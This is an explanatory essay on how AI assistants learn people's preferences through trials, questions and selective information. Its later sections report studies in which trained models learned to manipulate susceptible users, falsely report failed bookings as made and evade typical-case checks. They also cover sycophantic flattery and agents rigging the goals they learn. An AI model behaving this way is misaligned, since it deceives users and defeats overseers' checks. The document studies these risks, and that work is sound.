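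All of this evidence comes from simulated people. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a more realistic person, who weighed losses more than gains and misjudged small probabilities. The assistant knew the exact form of these biases and tried to correct for them. When the riskier option was better, the assistant's help raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, while an unbiased learner got 100.4. When the safer option was better, the person's caution already helped them, and the assistant lowered their return slightly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn but can't intervene, and argues that this problem is becoming more pressing as AI assistants become more personal.

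The models also assume that an option's value to a person doesn't change. Someone who spends a month above a bar may get used to the noise, or may become so sensitive to it that flats she used to like now seem loud. Her later requests would then reflect how the trial changed her as well as what she liked before it.

### What a trial costs

Exploring means deliberately accepting some bad outcomes. In the simulations, each option's chance of a good outcome was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of four such options works out 80% of the time on average, and a random one 50% of the time, so each random pick loses an average of 0.3 good outcomes. Trying all four options three times each would lose 3.6. The stay-or-switch learner with a well-trained assistant lost about that much over all 50 rounds, so a good assistant has to explore more selectively.

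Whether a trial is worthwhile also depends on whether the person is a satisficer. Suppose the AI could place the tenant in flat B for a month, learn her type for certain, and then move her to the best flat for the other 11 months. If moving took no money or effort, her expected score over the year would be 89.5, compared with 74 if she took A without a trial. A maximizer should agree to the month above the bar. But a tenant with a standard of 65 could have had flat C all year, at a steady 70. If she turns out to care about quiet, the trial puts her well below her standard for a month to get her something she had said she didn't need.

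An AI can offer a trial instead of imposing one. The assistant in the bandit model overrules requests without explanation. If it booked a traveller into a different hotel from the one she asked for, she would probably complain, even if the experiment was in her interest.

Some experiences, such as having a child, can't be tried out first. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what being a parent is like for them until they are one, and that becoming one may also change what they care about most. The value of information is hard to apply to such a choice because it compares outcomes by the person's preferences, which may differ before and after the experience, and the person can't go back and choose again. A new parent's honest report that they are glad they had the child doesn't settle what they wanted beforehand.

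Some philosophers reply that other people's experiences provide evidence. If most people like you were glad they did something, you have reason to expect that you would be too. This seems right about predicting satisfaction, but it doesn't settle which set of preferences should count. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become. An AI could help someone think about that, but it shouldn't treat having a child or emigrating for good as a way to gather data.

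### When the assistant narrows the choice

An AI that avoids risky trials may stop showing people anything unfamiliar. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B*** Effect*, tested what happens when language models choose for people. Their first study used about 110,000 real decisions to follow Facebook pages, made by 1,000 American users. For each user, GPT-4o was shown 50 pairs of pages the user already followed and chose one from each pair. A generic version was given no information about the user, while a personalised version was given their age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared the results with a random pick from each pair.

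Both versions favoured popular pages. Their selections were less distinctive than the random ones, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic version and 0.08 for the personalised one. The personalised version therefore kept users' selections more distinct from each other, but it narrowed the range of topics within each user's selection more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. These effects are small, and the analysis left out about one choice in six because a model's answer didn't clearly identify one of the two pages.

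In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and newer models then chose for them. The generic model's selections were much more mainstream than people's own, but slightly more varied. The personalised model's selections were more distinctive than people's own, but the items were more alike. The selections became narrower still when a model chose items one at a time rather than all at once, and when it worked from the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item.

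The study also varied the order in which people saw the catalogue, which was random, sorted by a generic model, or sorted for them personally. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. This is consistent with the example of the flats, because the order could still have changed which films people picked, and people had less reason to stop at the first acceptable film when they had to choose at least ten.

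Matz and colleagues warn that delegating choices could change who people become, but they didn't measure whether anyone's tastes narrowed afterwards. Their results do suggest that a hotel-booking assistant could have trouble learning what a traveller likes, because it chooses one night at a time and works from earlier bookings, the two conditions that narrowed the selections most. If it keeps booking places like the ones the traveller already knows, it will collect more evidence about those and none about the rest. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much an assistant explores, which would also let the traveller decide how many bad nights to risk.

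## What can an AI learn by asking questions and choosing what people are told?

An assistant that learns a traveller's preferences from their hotel bookings gets one piece of evidence a week, and the traveller sleeps badly in some of the rooms. It can learn faster by asking "Do you mind a room facing the street?", which takes a few seconds to answer. But the answer depends on what the traveller thinks of at the time and what they know about the street, and an AI that runs the conversation can influence both.

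### Choosing the next question

Many systems that learn preferences through conversation follow the same loop. The system keeps a set of hypotheses about the person, each with a probability. It works out which question's answer would best separate the hypotheses, and asks that question. It then raises the probability of the hypotheses that fit the answer, lowers the probability of the others, and starts again.

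For example, the AI may be unsure both what its tenant cares about and how good a flat has to be. If it treats the two as independent and uses the earlier probabilities, it has four hypotheses.

| | Standard of 65 | Standard of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about quiet | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Cares mostly about the commute | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Asking about quiet and commuting would give the AI 0.97 bits of information, and asking about the standard would give it 0.88, so it asks about quiet and commuting first. Once the tenant says quiet, a satisficing AI that can rely on the answer can choose flat A and stop, because A meets either standard.

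If the tenant's answers are right only 80% of the time, an answer of "quiet" raises the probability that they care mostly about quiet from 60% to 86%. To reach 90%, the AI would need to ask another question. A second answer that also favours quiet would raise the probability to 96%, provided the errors in the two answers are independent. Asking what annoyed the tenant about their last flat would therefore help more than rewording the first question.

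Real systems differ in when they stop asking questions. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, stops when the best remaining question is expected to provide less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best first question. In the example, the question about the standard is expected to provide 91% as much information as the question about quiet, so a system that applied this rule to everything it didn't know about the tenant would keep asking. VISTA counts only information that helps predict the answers it will need later. This avoids some pointless questions, but the rule still doesn't check whether an acceptable option is already available.

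Tiwari and colleagues' system keeps 200 weighted hypotheses by default. It can ask the user to compare two options, say which of two considerations matters more, state a rule, or propose a consideration that the system has missed. It scores each question by how much information it should provide. It stores rules separately because a requirement such as "no stairs" isn't the same as giving stairs a large weight. This partly solves the earlier problem of the tenant who uses a wheelchair, as long as the system asks for missing considerations before it settles on a flat.

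The loop also needs starting probabilities. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gets them by asking a language model to guess a user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for an improvement. On all seven datasets, these guesses predicted choices better than starting with no information. By one measure they were as informative as surveying about 6 to 40 users, but most of that information came from the model's knowledge of the task, not of the individual. The model was also far too confident in its guesses. An AI that starts too sure of what someone wants will undervalue its questions and stop asking too early.

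### What trials of these systems found

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests of a language model as an interviewer. They recruited 388 people and covered three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead.

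The interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven if speed counted too. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu when they saw it. When people write a rule, they can easily leave out things they would notice in an example.

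Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a description. This suggests the interviews didn't shift answers on average, but they could have made some people more tolerant of stealing bread and others less. Writing a description may also have changed the comparison group's preferences, since the poster experiment suggested that putting views into words can change what people choose.

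GPT-4 had no special training as an interviewer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model earned a reward for each missing detail that appeared in its final description. When the simulated user answered every question, training raised the share of missing details the model recovered from 28% to 78%. When the model had to guess without asking questions, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the questions.

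The researchers then tested the model with 76 people in 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the trained model and three times with the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Total words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
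| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photo's full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the photo | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Participants answered fewer questions with the trained model, but they read and wrote more. The gains in similarity roughly doubled, though they are small on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score doesn't prove people were more satisfied. The model was also poor at deciding when to stop asking questions. When simulations let it decide, it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when it had to ask one question for each missing detail.

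The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they already had the answers and the model only had to ask, as with the tenant who has sworn never to live above a bar again. The study doesn't show how well the same questions would work for someone who hadn't yet decided what they wanted.

### Prompts that start someone thinking

An AI helping a tenant choose a flat might ask "How many days a week do you work from home?" simply to get the answer. It could also ask "What would a Tuesday night above that bar be like?" to prompt the tenant to think, and what they say about the flats afterwards may be more useful than their answer. The AI could also offer a counter-argument, such as "You want quiet, but you've been out every evening this month," or ask the tenant to wait and come back to the question on Thursday.

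An AI has to interpret responses to the two kinds of prompt differently. When it updates its hypotheses after a factual answer, it assumes that the tenant's preferences have stayed the same and only its information has changed. A prompt to reflect may change the preferences themselves, so that a different hypothesis becomes true. The tenant's next answer may be a good guide to which flat to book, but it isn't evidence of what they wanted last week. The AI can distinguish the earlier preference from the later one by asking both before and after the prompt.

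*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured people's views on policy at three points: at the start, before a group discussion, and after it. Before the discussion, people who reflected with an AI's guidance had moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.30 for a static version of the exercise and 0.24 for the control group. But by the end, the average shift from the starting point was about the same in all three groups, at 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79. Guided reflection seems to have made people's views shift earlier but not further. The size of a shift doesn't show whether it was an improvement, and the paper leaves open whether people had reflected well or the AI had steered them.

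Counter-arguments are easier to evaluate when a question has a correct answer. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict applicants' chances of getting into a graduate programme. Their AI asked for the person's opinion on each aspect of the application, such as research ability, then discussed the points where the two disagreed, and either could change their estimate. In an exploratory study, people predicted more accurately with this system than with an AI that gave a recommendation and an explanation, and they were better at judging when to rely on it. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, which people and the AI got right only about half the time. A similar discussion might help a tenant predict how loud the bar will be, but the study didn't test whether it would help them decide how much they mind the noise.

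Ma and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people had to give their own answer first or wait for the AI's. This made them rely on the AI less, sometimes too little. An AI trying to learn people's preferences needs to hear their views before giving its own, so too little reliance is a smaller problem for it than too much.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, suggest using one or a few rounds of AI-guided reflection when people first encounter a divisive political topic. They compare this to social media messages that ask people to reconsider an abusive post before sending it. They also warn that language models tend to agree with their users, which can reinforce extreme views. Such an AI might offer only counter-arguments that the tenant can easily dismiss. User ratings wouldn't necessarily correct this, because people may enjoy having their opinions confirmed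 more than questioned.

### Deliberation in groups

The best-known AI system for group deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it finds a statement that a small group can agree on:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
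2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as if they were votes.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and criticize the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the members vote again.

A round takes about 15 minutes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the simulated election mattered most, so predicting what each member would accept contributed more than writing well.

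The groups were also less divided after the process, and on some topics people in different groups moved in the same direction. The AI wasn't arguing for a position, so members may have changed their minds because they had read other people's reasons. But a fluent statement of what everyone supposedly agrees on could also make agreement seem like the natural outcome, and the change in opinion would look the same in both cases.

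Inviting criticism changed how much weight the system's statements gave to minority views. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. Perhaps this happened because people who disagreed with the first statement had more to say about it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Suppose an AI helps a couple choose a flat, and one wants quiet while the other wants a short commute. The AI might find a statement that both endorse ("we want somewhere that works for our daily lives") without learning much about either of them. Or the one who wants quiet might give it up because the statement made it sound like a detail. Less disagreement therefore doesn't show that the AI has learned what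 each person wants.

Some people would also be missing from the results. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study, in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

### How true statements can steer

An AI can also learn from how someone responds to new facts, but even true facts can mislead people, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, an adviser decides what to investigate and must then report the result truthfully. The other person knows how the investigation works and draws the correct conclusion from the result.

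Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 30% chance that a street is quiet, and will take a flat there only if that chance is at least 50%. Without more information, the tenant refuses. An adviser who wants the tenant to accept could run a test that shows them for certain whether the street is quiet, and the tenant would then accept 30% of the time. But the adviser could make acceptance more likely by choosing a less informative test.

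Say that a noisy street has a bar that opens on four nights a week, while a quiet street is silent every night. The adviser measures the noise on one night, chosen at random, and reports the result. A quiet street always passes this test, and a noisy one passes with probability 3/7. Out of 100 such streets, 30 are quiet and all of them pass. Of the 70 noisy streets, 30 pass as well. So 60 streets pass, and half of them are quiet. After a pass, the probability that the street is quiet is exactly

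0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7) = 0.5

and the tenant takes the flat. After a fail, they know that the street is noisy and refuse. They therefore accept 60% of the time, even though the adviser has told them nothing false and they have reasoned perfectly.

No test could make the tenant accept with a probability above 0.6. Before the test, the belief the tenant expects to hold afterwards must equal their current belief of 0.3. Otherwise, they should already have changed their mind. If they accept with probability a, and only when their belief is at least 0.5, then their expected belief is at least 0.5 · a. So 0.5 · a can't be more than 0.3, and a can't be more than 0.6.

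The adviser's test is less impressive when judged by its value to the tenant. A tenant who accepts at a probability of 0.5 must gain as much from a quiet street as they lose from a noisy one. The table shows how much different tests are worth to this tenant when the gain and the loss are both 1.

| Nights measured | Chance of taking the flat | Chance of ending up on a noisy street | Average benefit to the tenant |
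|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 or more | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The adviser succeeds twice as often with the one-night test as with a conclusive test, but the tenant gains nothing from it. Adding a second night would benefit the tenant somewhat but reduce the adviser's acceptances by a third.

This tenant knew that the adviser had measured on only one night. Most people don't ask how someone produced a reassuring fact. A tenant who took one quiet night as proof would accept just as often, but would be certain of something that had only a 50% chance of being true. In practice an adviser may also be able to test several times and mention only the good result, which isn't possible in the model.

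### Informing someone or getting an answer

An AI that earns no commission might still have a reason to reveal less than it knows. Suppose it wants to find out how much risk of noise the tenant will accept. They may take a flat if the probability that the street is quiet is 0.5, or they may insist on 0.7. If the AI reports four nights of measurements, the tenant knows for certain whether the street is quiet and would make the same decision with either standard, so the AI learns nothing about which one they have. If it reports one quiet night, the tenant thinks the probability is 0.5, and their decision reveals their standard.

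The facts that would best inform the tenant are therefore different from those that would best reveal their preferences, but in this case the AI can provide both. It can tell the tenant about one night, ask what they would do if that were all they knew, and then report the other nights before they sign. It could also ask directly whether they would take a flat with an even chance of noise. The direct question seems safer, because asking for a decision before reporting everything carries some risk: a person who has said yes to a flat may like it more afterwards. The AI shouldn't stop after reporting the first night just because it has learned what the tenant prefers.

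The same goes for facts that an AI picks because they produce a quick decision. An AI might truthfully tell a hesitant tenant that two other people are viewing a flat that afternoon, and the tenant may respond with a firm yes. The AI could then record a clear preference for the flat when it had only observed a fear of losing it.

### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that AI should help people by asking questions instead of nudging them. He accepts that people will need AI to cope with the number of choices they face. But a nudge steers people towards an outcome its designer chose, and an AI could nudge each person differently in almost every area of life, so nobody would see enough of anyone else's nudges to object to them.

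Koralus thinks a question can change someone's mind and the new view can still be their own. In his example, someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks them about a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon and correctly believes it is noon. Most people conclude that this person doesn't know the time, and give up the definition. The philosopher's question prompted the change, but they changed their mind for reasons they accept.

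Koralus explains what makes a question helpful using the idea of *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means relating to questions). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if they would keep it after considering any further question from an appropriate range. Koralus compares a good AI to a philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject without trying to convert them to the tutor's own view.

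Koralus doesn't claim that every question does this. A delivery app might ask a hurried customer who usually orders fish and vegetables, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" Worried about missing out, they order something else, for a reason they would reject if they thought about it. Koralus therefore requires the AI to aim at helping the person reach equilibrium. Much of the difficulty then lies in deciding which questions are appropriate. He leaves this to the shared and changing standards of communities of truth-seekers, which is plausible for philosophy or science but harder to apply to choosing a flat.

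Questions pose a problem for satisficers. Koralus says that someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether there is an even better table elsewhere, although once they have considered the other table, it would be irrational to deny that it is better. Similarly, a tenant may be happy with flat C until an AI asks, "Would you like a balcony?" The question doesn't pressure or mislead the tenant, who might give the same answer after any amount of reflection. But it may still leave them less content with a flat they had thought was good enough.

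Questions can also affect what people do after answering them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing a flat in Chicago, with a list of firm requirements for each. For half the participants, the AI asked two questions about their preferences before making its recommendation. Each question offered two reasonable options and described an advantage and a disadvantage of each. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

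| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged when it met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged when it broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the AI understood them better and reported less need to double-check its work, though they didn't trust it significantly more in general. They were also most likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision that the AI had asked about, leaving 72% of those faulty paragraphs unchanged, compared with 59% of the faulty paragraphs on other subjects. For example, an AI might ask whether someone would rather install a smart lock themselves, and then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive a week too late.

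Part of the higher acceptance was justified, because the recommendations that followed questions suited people better. The AI tailored them to people's answers, while the other group got options picked at random. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of tailoring. People pointed out a planted mistake 38% of the time without questions and 30% of the time with them, a difference too small to rule out chance. Still, the questions were about as balanced as questions can be, and people seemed to check the results less carefully after answering them.

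This matters for an AI that learns from what people accept, because if the tenant agrees to a flat more readily after the AI has asked about quiet, their agreement is weaker evidence that the flat is good enough. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the AI check its recommendations more carefully on the subjects it has asked about, and that it ask people afterwards to compare the recommendation with their requirements. For the tenant on the possibly noisy street, a useful question then would be what the adviser heard on the other six nights.

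## Can an AI that learns preferences be kept from changing them to suit itself?

An AI that learns from which flats people accept can win more acceptances by finding flats that suit them better or by making them easier to please. Suppose the tenant's standard is 80. The AI can ask whether she cares more about quiet or the commute, then book flat A or flat B, whichever suits her. Or it can tell her that nobody in this city gets everything they want, persuade her to lower her standard to 65, and book flat C. The table covers the case where she answers correctly and the persuasion always works.

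| Plan | Chance of success by her final standard | Chance of success by her original standard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then book A or B | 1 | 1 | 92 |
| Talk her down to 65, then book C | 1 | 0 | 70 |

If the AI counts success by the standard she holds at the end, it has no reason to prefer asking to persuading, and its choice will depend on small practical details. If her answers are right only 80% of the time, for example, persuasion looks better than asking. Even persuasion that works half the time looks better if the AI asks its question whenever persuasion fails, because the chance of success is then 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 for asking alone.

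Ruan (2026) makes a similar point about whole economies in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. A system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create or narrow, and people's choices will then be weak evidence of how well off they are.

### Does a modest target help?

An AI that maximizes the tenant's final rating always has something to gain from changing her. If she values quiet, she rates flat A at 90 points. But if the AI could make her care mostly about the commute, she would rate flat B at 95, and if it could make her adore the flat, she would give it 100. A satisficing AI gains nothing from influencing her once it can meet her standard by honest means. If she accepts 65, flat C already passes. If her standard is 80, the AI still has no reason to change her, provided it can rely on her answer.

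However, satisficing also creates an incentive to lower the tenant's aspiration level. An AI that maximizes the flat's score doesn't have this incentive, because lowering the level doesn't raise any flat's score. A satisficing AI succeeds when it finds a flat that meets the level, so it can succeed by lowering the level.

The level is probably also easier to change than her tastes. In Simon's account, it falls when satisfactory options are hard to find. An AI that controls the listings could lower it by showing her five bad flats before C, without lying or even commenting on them.

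The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a similar change in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when, like the fox's, they shift to fit what the person can get, through a process the person doesn't notice or control. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available.

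Elster wasn't writing about AI advisers, so applying his idea to the tenant is an inference. Her case seems worse than the fox's. The fox loses nothing by giving up on grapes it could never have reached, but flats A and B are on the market, and one of them would have met her original standard.

Lowering a standard can also be good advice. If no flat in the city scored 80 at a rent the tenant could pay, an honest adviser would tell her so, and she might settle on 65. An AI that looks only at her final standard would count this as no more successful than talking her out of a flat she could have had.

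Satisficing therefore makes an AI less likely to influence people's preferences if the AI can't affect the threshold it has to reach, but it may do harm if the AI can.

### Rigging what there is to learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. The paper treats a learning process as a rule that turns everything the AI has done and observed into a goal, or probabilities over several goals.

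A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the goal and the AI's actions can only reveal those facts. Otherwise it is influenceable. A process is *riggable* if the AI can change the goal it ends up with on average. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes are not riggable.

In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, but becoming a doctor is harder, so it brings only 1. This rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

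| What the child expects | Class | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both would reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Influenceable but not riggable | The odds stay even, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent settles the career |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

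In the riggable case, the child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 for every career, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still better than 1. A child who only wanted to discover the right career would never accept that penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabelling the goals is enough to make any riggable process behave in this self-defeating way.

A process that isn't riggable can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it gets its reward when the other side wins. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will swap the goals.

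In a small simulated grid, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent to collect either money or a stethoscope after consulting a parent. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. As long as it hadn't asked, it could count both goals as equally likely, which gave the trip a score of 4.9 points. The trip was worth −0.1 under the goal the parents would have given it. When the mother was sure to say "banker", the agent went to ask her, although it could already predict her answer.

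If the tenant's goal is whatever standard she states at the end, the AI's task is riggable in the same way. She will say 80 if the AI asks about quiet and 65 if it persuades her to lower her standard. An AI that expected her to say 80 might also avoid the subject, like the agent that stayed away from its parents.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process. They imagine telling an AI to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could write the goal itself. If they instead told it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if the AI had never been switched on, it could still write one but would gain nothing from it. For the tenant, the corresponding goal is the standard she would have held if the AI had never mentioned standards.

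Designers would have to define such a goal precisely in advance, which is hard even for a phrase like "asking a parent". Armstrong and colleagues also expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. That would be troubling, because people usually want to be able to correct an AI that has misunderstood them.

A further difficulty is that when the AI's job is to help people work out what they want, the preferences they would have had without it are the ones they needed help with. The buyer of hiking boots, for example, would never have heard of lug depth without the AI.

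### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should aim for when preferences change over time. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an AI acts in a series of situations and each step earns a reward. In their version, the *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, the person also has a mental state θ, covering anything that affects how they judge what happens, including beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The total reward over H steps is

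Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

where sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the AI's action. The formula leaves open which θ should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and the last column of the table applies them to the tenant.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Does talking her down and booking C succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at the time | Yes, once her standard has fallen |
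| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Yes |
| Initial reward | Those she held at the start | No |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have held at the time without the AI | Only if her standard would have fallen anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at the time, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The constraint forbids it |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds at the time, with no regard to later steps | Only if it pays off within one step |
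| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Only if they choose the lower standard |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to hold | Only if she had no chance of reaching 80 without the AI |

Real-time reward can lead an AI to change a person's preferences, even though it sounds reasonable to score each moment by the preferences the person has at the time. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is positive from the third step onwards, so an AI with this objective converts him.

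Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case where the AI can change someone only once, and permanently. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. This helps show when satisficing works. If the AI counts each month of the lease as a pass or a fail, and can pass every month honestly, influence can't raise its average. If its honest methods pass only 80% of the time, influence could raise the average, and a longer lease makes using it more worthwhile.

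Shortening the AI's planning period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps, but it also makes the AI ignore long-term harm. An AI that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even if users later lose trust in its recommendations.

An AI judged by a tenant's initial preferences gains nothing by persuading the tenant to accept less, but this way of judging can lock people into views they would have outgrown. In an earlier example, a tenant's standard rose from 60 to 80 because an assistant had made viewings easier. An AI bound to the original standard would still consider a flat scoring 60 good enough. Judging by initial preferences can even lead an AI to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into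 poetry and keeps him at it, although he turns out to hate the life.

### Why unanimity favours doing nothing

Unambiguous improvement looks like the safest objective in the table. It lets the AI influence someone only if the result is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, according to every set of preferences that person could come to hold. Among the plans that meet this condition, the AI picks one that it couldn't improve according to any set without making it worse according to another.

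This works well if only the tenant's standard can change. Each of flats A and B meets both the 65 and the 80 standard when given to the right type of tenant, so the AI can ask its question and book a flat based on the answer.

But suppose the AI could also change which of the two matters more to her. She now cares mostly about quiet, and if the AI did nothing she would take flat C and get 70. Flat A would give her 90, but if she came to care about the commute, she would score it at 50. Flat B would be worse than C by her present preferences. Choosing at random between A and B doesn't help, because whatever the odds, one of the two sets of preferences gives an expected score below 70. The AI therefore has to leave her with C, even though she has said she wants quiet, because of preferences she doesn't have and may never have.

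The more ways an AI could change someone, the more preferences get a veto, so the rule is most restrictive for the most persuasive systems. That may be right for a system that could turn people into conspiracy theorists, but it is excessive for one that books flats. A designer could reduce the number of vetoes by excluding preferences that only manipulation would produce, but would then need to know what counts as manipulation, a judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

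Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe harmful influence in one story and welcome influence in another, so we can't make that judgement from the mathematics. If Bob began as a conspiracy theorist and the AI talked him out of it, most people would be pleased. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

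Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. They are still fairly hopeful, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wants are changing.

### What happens when models learn from users' ratings

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving something out.

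In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. One booking assistant, for example, learned to tell users it had made a booking when the attempt had failed. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check of typical conversations could easily have missed the problem. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

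The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would happen with real users, because the users were simulated. And lying about a booking earns a good rating without changing what anyone wants.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

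Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who consulted a flattering model about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. This is closer to the tenant's lowered standard, because the model both changed what people were inclined to do and got better ratings. A developer who trained on those ratings would unintentionally reward the change.

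### Taking away the gain

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove an AI's incentive to change people's preferences, so that nobody has to specify which preferences it should encourage. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to damage it by deliberately influencing it. A person's preferences are a typical example.

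Their AI counts only the effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate part. Applied to the tenant, the calculation goes like this:

1. The designers choose a default action, such as not commenting on her standard.
2. The AI estimates what her standard would be after that default. Here it would stay at 80.
3. For each plan, the AI works out how well the plan would do if her standard were 80, even if the plan would in fact lower it.
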